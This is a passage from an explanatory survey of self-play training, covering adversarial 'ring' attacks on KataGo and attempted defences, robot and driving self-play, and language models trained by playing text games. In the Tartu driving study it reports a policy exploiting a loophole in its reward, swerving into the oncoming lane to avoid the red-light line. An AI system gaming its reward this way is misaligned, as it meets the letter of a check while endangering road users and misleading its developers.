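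Those five were hard cases because they came from games KataGo had lost even with a million simulations. But much smaller searches are already impractically slow. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, and the adversary still won 72% of games at that level. KataGo also owed some of its wins to the adversary's blunders. In 50 games against KataGo with a million simulations, the adversary lost nine, five of them after reaching a winning position.

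Search helps because it makes the attack succeed less often and require more computation, but it relies on the same network to evaluate the positions it reaches. If the network evaluates a doomed ring of stones as safe, the search finds no evidence of the error until it reaches the capture, and an adversary can learn to set up captures that take more moves.

### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from ring positions. The original adversary then won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even though the network used only 32 simulations. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, using about half as much computation as before, and it won 47% of games against the same network with 4,096 simulations.

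Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence after more training, along with two others, in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* Their criteria included whether the program still made game-losing blunders that a human wouldn't, and how much computation a new attack required.

**Training on ring positions.** KataGo's developers kept adding ring positions until they made up a few tenths of a percent of the starting points in self-play. The resulting program never lost to the original adversary, but one retrained adversary won 92% of games after using 8% of the computation spent on the defence. Another exploited a different kind of mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. KataGo plays as if it can capture a stone in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group it had treated as dead survives.

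Tseng and colleagues alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. A new adversary then trained against the improved program. With moderate search, each defended version usually beat every adversary it had already faced, but the next adversary could usually beat it.

KataGo uses a convolutional network, in which each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring points. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe, and that this rule fails on large groups. The rule could easily fail on a ring of stones, because each part of the ring looks well connected. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, whose layers can relate distant parts of the board directly.

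The table shows how each defence fared against newly trained adversaries.

| Defended program | Attack | Simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
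| After nine rounds | Ring, trained separately | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The nine rounds gave some protection. The separately trained adversary, which took less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim, did well against light search but had almost no success at 4,096 simulations, where the original KataGo had lost nearly every game. The adversary from the final round did much better, with 26% of the victim's training computation. A defence that makes attacks take more computation is useful, but here they still took far less than training the victim.

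The transformer result is the best evidence against blaming the architecture. The program was weaker than KataGo, but it reached the level of top humans with 32,768 simulations and won two of three games against professionals. It lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer. Convolution can't be the whole cause if a program without it has the same weakness, though it may still contribute. Tseng and colleagues don't rule out that a much deeper transformer or some other design would help. They cite separate work in which a hybrid of the two network types handled ring positions better than a convolutional network but still made mistakes.

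### Why self-play missed it

The ring fits the earlier account of a misjudgement that both copies share. Both rate it as safe, so neither plays the many moves needed to capture it, and no game result corrects the error.

An adversary that starts from random weights doesn't share this misjudgement. Gleave and colleagues point out that it can therefore beat a victim whose self-play has reached a local equilibrium, where neither copy gains from a small change in policy but a very different policy would win.

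The earlier passing attack shows how wrong a network can be about positions that were rare in its training. One move before the end of the games it lost, KataGo's network predicted a win by 135 points on average, but it lost by 86. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the final scores to within about two points. A neural network can therefore judge such positions accurately if it has trained on them.

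Lack of practice can't fully explain KataGo's losses, though. During the repeated attack and defence, KataGo trained on a great many rings and still lost when the next adversary changed the ring's size or the shape of the stones inside it. A human who understands one ring can handle the others. The network seems to have learned particular kinds of ring without learning the general rule. Tseng and colleagues therefore say that defences don't generalise efficiently from the attacks used in training, and that training doesn't contain enough variety.

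Tseng and colleagues argue against self-play by elimination. Many Go programs share the weakness, convolution isn't the cause, and AlphaZero-style training is the most obvious remaining explanation. But the programs also share deep learning, which might be to blame. A direct test would train an equally strong Go program by another method and attack it with the same effort. Tseng and colleagues suggest PSRO or the regularised method behind DeepNash, but they didn't try either. PSRO at least aims at variety, but it is less clear why regularisation, which mainly prevents cycling, would lead a program to discover rings.

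They also suggest finding ways to generate attacks with less computation. In the nine rounds, training the adversaries took 18 times as much computation as training the defences, so a faster attack method would allow many more rounds. It is an open question whether more rounds would leave adversaries with no new ring attacks to find, and there are other kinds of attack, such as the gift attack.

### Shin Jinseo's match

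In July 2026, Shin Jinseo of South Korea, the top-ranked human player, beat KataGo two games to one in Seoul, with a two-stone head start in every game. In the deciding game, this head start put him 18.5 points ahead before KataGo's first move and gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning, as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

The time limits also favoured Shin. He had five hours per game, plus 30-second overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds for each move. KataGo also had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the newspaper 羊城晚报.

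Even so, Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves, according to *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽* (이, 2026). He won the second by 4.5 points, though he said afterwards that at one stage he had thought he was losing. He won the third by 11.5 points. He planned to avoid fights and protect his lead. In the second game he chose a long, well-studied opening sequence that settled a large part of the board early, leaving KataGo less room to catch up.

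Three games are too few to establish who is stronger, even with the head start. If KataGo won 75% of such games in the long run, Shin would win a three-game match about 16% of the time. The result was still surprising because KataGo had dominated earlier two-stone games against professionals. The size of the head start also indicates the gap between them, since a lead that should win 99% of games between equally strong players gave the best human in the world a close match.

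That gap concerns average strength, meaning how well KataGo does against people who try to play good Go. Worst-case strength is how well it does against whoever is best at beating it, and by that measure the gap reverses. Shin received two stones and won narrowly. Pelrine, who is much weaker than Shin at ordinary Go, gave a version of KataGo nine stones and won. The two players faced different versions under different conditions, so one can't simply add the handicaps together, but knowing about a single weakness was evidently worth far more than the difference in skill between them.

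PC Gamer, in *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, described Shin as the first human to defeat KataGo, which overlooks Pelrine's wins. Shin won differently, by keeping a lead on territory against a stronger program. His games don't show whether the 2026 program was still vulnerable to the ring, because surrounding a large group means starting a long fight, and he was trying to avoid those.

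## Self-play in robotics and language models

AlphaZero's chess network can only play chess. Researchers are testing whether competition can also teach more widely useful skills. Roboticists train controllers against each other in simulation and then run them on real robots. Other researchers train language models on simple text games and then test them on mathematics and logic.

### Drone racing

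Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two small quadcopters together to race through a course of gates. They rewarded the drones mainly for results, whereas the usual method trains one drone alone and rewards it at every step for getting closer to the next gate. A drone got 10 points for passing a gate in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for finishing a lap first. It lost points for crashing and for sharp turning commands.

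Each drone had its own network, so this was competition between two learners rather than strict self-play. The game wasn't quite zero-sum either, because both drones earned points at the gates.

In simulation, the drone that trained alone with the usual reward completed every three-lap run on the easier course without obstacles, but none with them. Flying around an obstacle means briefly moving away from the gate, which the usual reward penalises. The competitive policy won an average of 91% of its simulated races against three other methods. One of these used the same rewards but trained without an opponent, and it never completed a run on the harder course with obstacles. Training against an opponent therefore made a difference, as did the simpler reward.

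The policies then flew real drones without further training. The competitive policy's average speed differed from its simulated speed by 0.43 metres per second, compared with 0.76 for the usual method, and it crashed less often. It was the only method to complete the easier course with obstacles. On the harder course, it won two of three races against the usual method and drew the third after a collision.

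Three races is a very small sample, and the drones relied on a room with 25 motion-capture cameras to track their own and their rival's positions. The competitive policy also drew all three real races against a policy that flew so badly outside simulation that it consistently lost to the rest. The competitive policy crashed in each race, twice with a clear lead and once at the start. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute this to the opponent's bad flying, which created situations that the competitive policy had not met in training. The simulated runner that fell over when its opponent lay down had a similar problem, although nobody had trained the drone's opponent to cause it.

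### Boxing, table tennis and soccer

Cycling also appears in physical contests. *RoboStriker* (2026) describes oscillating tactics in humanoid boxers that learned through naive self-play and finds that fictitious self-play reduced the oscillation. Its method applies neural fictitious self-play to a learned set of movements instead of to individual joint commands. In simulation, boxers trained this way won 76% of bouts against those trained with naive self-play and 69% against those trained with fictitious self-play.

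*KlaskTron* (2026) compares ways of choosing training opponents for a robot version of the table game Klask. Always training against the best past version was unstable because the opponents weren't varied enough. Drawing opponents from a pool of past versions worked, and favoring recent versions made little difference.

*From Hitter to Player* (2026) separates strategy from physical skill in humanoid table tennis. The robot first learned to hit the ball to a chosen spot. The researchers then froze this skill and trained only the choice of target through competitive self-play. The learned strategy won 89% of points against a player that always aimed at the centre, 82% against one that aimed at random, and 73% against one that aimed away from its opponent. All the players had the same physical skills, so the gains came from strategy. These opponents followed simple fixed rules, and an opponent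 that adapts might do much better. The system also ran on a real robot that played against people.

Skild AI announced a soccer-playing humanoid in September 2026. According to the company's *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the policy trained in simulation against recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. The company reports that the policy learned to dribble, shield the ball and tackle, and that it worked on a real robot after 140 years of simulated play. The announcement includes video of a match but no scores, number of matches or failure rate. The policy started from a model that had learned from human videos and other data, so self-play was not its only source of skill.

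### Driving is not zero-sum

In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) used self-play to train a driving policy. One network controlled every car, truck, cyclist and pedestrian in a simulated town, up to 150 at a time. Each road user received rewards for reaching its destination and staying in its lane, and penalties for collisions, running red lights and harsh braking. The weights on these rewards and penalties varied at random, so some drivers were cautious and a few were willing to drive against traffic. Road users couldn't see each other's weights.

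Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on eight graphics processors. To save computation, the program discarded the samples with the smallest estimated advantages, up to 80% of the total. Ataraxos uses a similar filter.

Driving isn't a zero-sum game, since both drivers lose in a collision and both gain by arriving safely. The minimax guarantee therefore doesn't apply, and preparing for the worst-case opponent would make little sense. That opponent is a driver trying to hit you, and the safest response may be not to drive.

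Equilibria are also no longer interchangeable, as in Nash's example of two players who have to match choices. If one training run settles on keeping left and another on keeping right, cars from the two runs will collide head-on. A policy that drives perfectly among copies of itself may therefore be dangerous among human drivers.

Tests in other traffic are therefore more informative. The policy beat the previous best results on three driving benchmarks without training on their data. One of them, Waymax, starts its scenarios from recordings of real traffic, and there the policy had collisions in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined all 187 and judged that the policy could have avoided only five. Most of the others happened because another car hit the policy's car or because the scenario began with a collision.

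However, the other cars in Waymax follow simple driving formulas, so they don't react as people would. The policy's most striking result, an average of 17.5 years of driving between incidents, comes from simulated traffic made up of its own copies, so it shows how rarely the copies hit each other.

### Giving way by a private rule

Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, tried a similar method on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it in a real car. Their networks were about a tenth of the size and trained on 57 or 630 years of driving. On the CARLA simulator's standard test routes, the networks scored about 30 out of 100, compared with 93 for the larger system.

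One experiment shows how copies can agree on the wrong convention. The researchers set up 63 situations in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither slowed down. A line on the side road marked where its driver should give way. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of cases. Hiding the line from the cars changed the outcome in only one case. The cars had learned to avoid each other by a different rule from the one human drivers follow. The reward didn't penalise ignoring the line, so they had no particular reason to learn the human rule.

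This causes problems with drivers who follow other rules. In CARLA, the policy sometimes pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming car, and both cars braked and stayed stopped. Sisask and colleagues say that relying too heavily on other drivers' cooperation was one reason for the low scores.

The policy also exploited a loophole in its reward. The penalty for running a red light applied only when a car crossed a line painted across its own lane, so the policy sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane to avoid the line. This explained about 16% of the 110 red-light violations that the researchers inspected. Most of the rest came from a difference between the two simulators' definitions of a violation.

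One remedy is to add human driving data. *SPACeR* (2025) regularises the self-play policy towards a model of human driving. Methods for zero-sum games use similar regularisation to stop policies from cycling, but *SPACeR* uses it to select the convention that people use.

A little human data can help when self-play practice is limited, but more varied practice can help more. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), a driving policy trained on 100 maps caused collisions in 28.9% of tests with formula-driven traffic. Adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 16.8%, while training on 1,000 maps without human data reduced it to 5.8%.

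### One language model in both seats

A language model can play a text game against itself if a program manages the turns. The program prompts the model with the rules, the current position and which player's turn it is. The model writes out some reasoning and ends with a move. The program applies the move and prompts the same model as the other player. When the game ends, the program assigns each response the result of the player it was written for.

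Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, give each seat $p$ in each game $G$ its own baseline, a running average of that seat's returns:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)\,R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}.$$

The constant $\alpha$ sets how slowly the average changes. The update multiplies the gradient by $A_{G,p}$ instead of the return $R_p$. A single baseline for both seats would be useless because their returns always average to zero.

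Separate baselines for each seat make the updates less noisy without changing their average. If the first seat wins 80% of games and there are no draws, the baselines settle near +0.6 and −0.6, and the average squared multiplier on the gradient falls from 1 to $1 - 0.6^2 = 0.64$.

When Liu and colleagues removed the baselines, the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and it began to answer with a bare move. Its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With the baselines, responses stayed at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the noise. In a balanced game, both baselines would be close to zero and make little difference, so their explanation depends on how much the training games favoured one seat.

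### SPIRAL's results

Liu and colleagues trained models on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple trading game. As a control, they also trained copies of each model to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model. The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general reasoning, none of which were used in training.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
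| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, with little or no training in following instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two had already learned to follow instructions or reason at length, and they gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points.

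Self-play on Kuhn poker alone, a game with three cards, raised the smallest model's score to 43.4 and produced nine tenths of the gain. It is more likely that training made the model use abilities it already had than that Kuhn poker taught it so much mathematics. This would also explain why the other two models gained so little.

The game results support this reading. The table shows the win rates of three versions of Qwen3-4B against Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, averaged over the three training games and over three new ones.

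| Model | Training games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 18% | 19% |
| Base model after self-play | 47% | 72% |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 49% | 66% |

Self-play helped a lot, but the standard version did about as well without it. The base model did worse than random play at tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, probably because it often failed to give a valid move.

### GameSmith: more games

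Three games are a narrow training set. GameSmith, which Li and colleagues built in 2026, uses a language model to write more games. Each new game fits one of three templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting on hidden cards, or trading resources. The template's fixed code hides private information and ensures that rewards sum to zero. The model invents the rules in response to one prompt and programs the parts that differ from the template in response to another. In one of the resulting games, a player who completes a line loses.

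Automatic tests then replay each game with the same random seeds and moves to look for errors. A different language model programs the game from the written rules alone, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results. To check the tests, Li and colleagues planted 30 errors in existing games, and the tests caught them all. When the researchers reversed who wins, only the comparison between the two versions revealed the error.

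The model generated 80 candidate games, of which 26 entered the collection. Adding the three SPIRAL games brought the total to 29 families. Changing the rules, board sizes and symbols produced 336 variants.

Training has two stages. First, a larger model, Qwen3-32B, plays the games against itself, and the smaller model learns to imitate its reasoning and moves. The smaller model then plays against itself. With so many variants, a separate running average for each seat of each variant is often out of date, because the model rarely plays the same variant twice in quick succession. Li and colleagues therefore combine two estimates:

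$$b = \frac{K\,\bar y + \kappa\, m}{K + \kappa}.$$

Here $\bar y$ is the average return from the $K$ other games the model just played in the same variant and seat, and $m$ is a prediction based on results across the whole collection. The constant $\kappa$ is 4, and $K$ is usually 4, so the two estimates count equally. If the other games average +0.5 and the prediction is +0.1, the baseline is +0.3 and a win counts as +0.7. The full method also subtracts half of an estimate of how good the current position is.

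The table gives average scores on 13 tests. All the imitation runs use the same teacher and the same amount of text, except that the second row leaves out the reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Mistral-Nemo | GLM-4-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 53.5 | 43.1 | 54.3 |
| Imitating game moves without reasoning | 28.8 | 13.3 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
| Imitating reasoning on non-game problems | 60.8 | 67.2 | 53.7 | 61.8 |
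| Imitating reasoning on SPIRAL's games | 60.6 | 68.4 | 42.7 | 62.7 |
| Imitating reasoning on GameSmith's games | 62.5 | 70.3 | 47.9 | 65.1 |
| The same, followed by self-play | 64.9 | 73.1 | 48.8 | 65.4 |

Imitation produced most of the gain. Self-play with the new baseline added 0.3 to 2.8 points. With SPIRAL's baseline on the same games, self-play improved two of the four models by 0.2 and 1.7 points and made the other two slightly worse.

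A wider range of games also helped. Training on 23 families of games instead of 4, with the same amount of text, raised the smallest model's score from 59.1 to 63.5. Adding more recorded games from the same families made little difference after the first 1,000 or so.

Li and colleagues also tested the smallest model on 54 variants it had not trained on, in best-of-three matches against an instruction-tuned model of the same size. It won 39.7% of matches after imitation and 42.5% after self-play. It still lost more often than it won after self-play, but it did better than a model trained in the same two stages on SPIRAL's games, which won 33.5%.

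### Competition, longer reasoning or output format?

Learning the output format can't explain the gains by itself. In GameSmith, training models to imitate the moves without the reasoning made every model much worse, because the models learned to answer immediately. That control also removed the reasoning, so SPIRAL provides a cleaner test of the format's effect. There, a model trained against a random opponent practised the same format in the same games, and its performance collapsed.

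SPIRAL's scores rose while its responses stayed roughly the same length, so longer answers don't explain the improvement either. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more. Liu and colleagues used another language model to label reasoning patterns and found that case-by-case reasoning was about equally common in late games (72%) and in mathematics solutions (71%). This is only a correlation, and it depends on the labels being accurate.

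The evidence that competition itself helps is weaker. In GameSmith, Qwen3-4B-Base gained 17 points from imitating reasoning about games and 15.3 from imitating reasoning about other problems. For Mistral-Nemo, the non-game reasoning worked better. Games still have the advantage that nobody has to write or check the answers.

In SPIRAL, self-play worked better than training against fixed language models, but the comparison may have favoured self-play. At step 16, the model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent was losing every game, so it had almost no signal to learn from. Self-play may have helped mainly by keeping the matches even. A more direct test would compare self-play with reinforcement learning on ordinary problems of suitable difficulty, using the same model and amount of computation.

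### Signs of cycling and narrow play

Liu and colleagues report that, at three points in training, their model won 52.3%, 51.7% and 50.9% of games against the version from 16 steps earlier. They take these nearly even scores as a sign of continued learning, but a model that had stopped improving or was cycling between strategies could produce them too. Matches between versions from throughout training, like those played for Ataraxos, would be a better test.

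There is better evidence that small sets of games become less useful for training as self-play continues. On SPIRAL's three games, draws rose from about 10% of games to between 25% and 31% during self-play, which weakens the training signal. On GameSmith's games, the share of draws stayed at 15% or less.

GameSmith also measured a form of overfitting to the text. The same game can be presented with different symbols or coordinates, and a player who understood the game would do equally well with every version. But the model's average results varied considerably between versions. The variance fell from 0.70 to 0.50 early in training and then stopped falling.

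Commercial language models can play narrowly too. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found that all ten models in their chess tournament favoured the same opening, the Sicilian Defence, and added a separate test that makes models handle other openings. The models may have picked up this habit from human games, so the finding doesn't show that self-play caused it.

### Language models in tournaments

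The newest models differ widely in playing strength. *TextCraft* (2026) reports a tournament from late 2026 in which 18 entrants each played 100 games of a text-based strategy game. GPT-6 Astra won 96 and lost 4. Claude Fable 5.1 won 82, Claude Opus 5 won 76 and Gemini 3.7 Flash won 66.

How language models rank in competitive games depends on which games and models are included. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) rates 39 models over ten games, including chess, checkers and poker. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with an Elo rating of 424, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 361 and GPT-6.1 Sol at 278. Carbon's lead over Argon corresponds to winning about 59% of games between them, but Carbon costs almost four times as much per turn.

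These ratings only compare language models with one another. *Not Yet* (2026) reports that people did better than language models in a 2026 tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players secretly divide forces between battlefields. Each entrant submitted a fixed strategy that played every other strategy once, so success depended on predicting what the other entrants would do.
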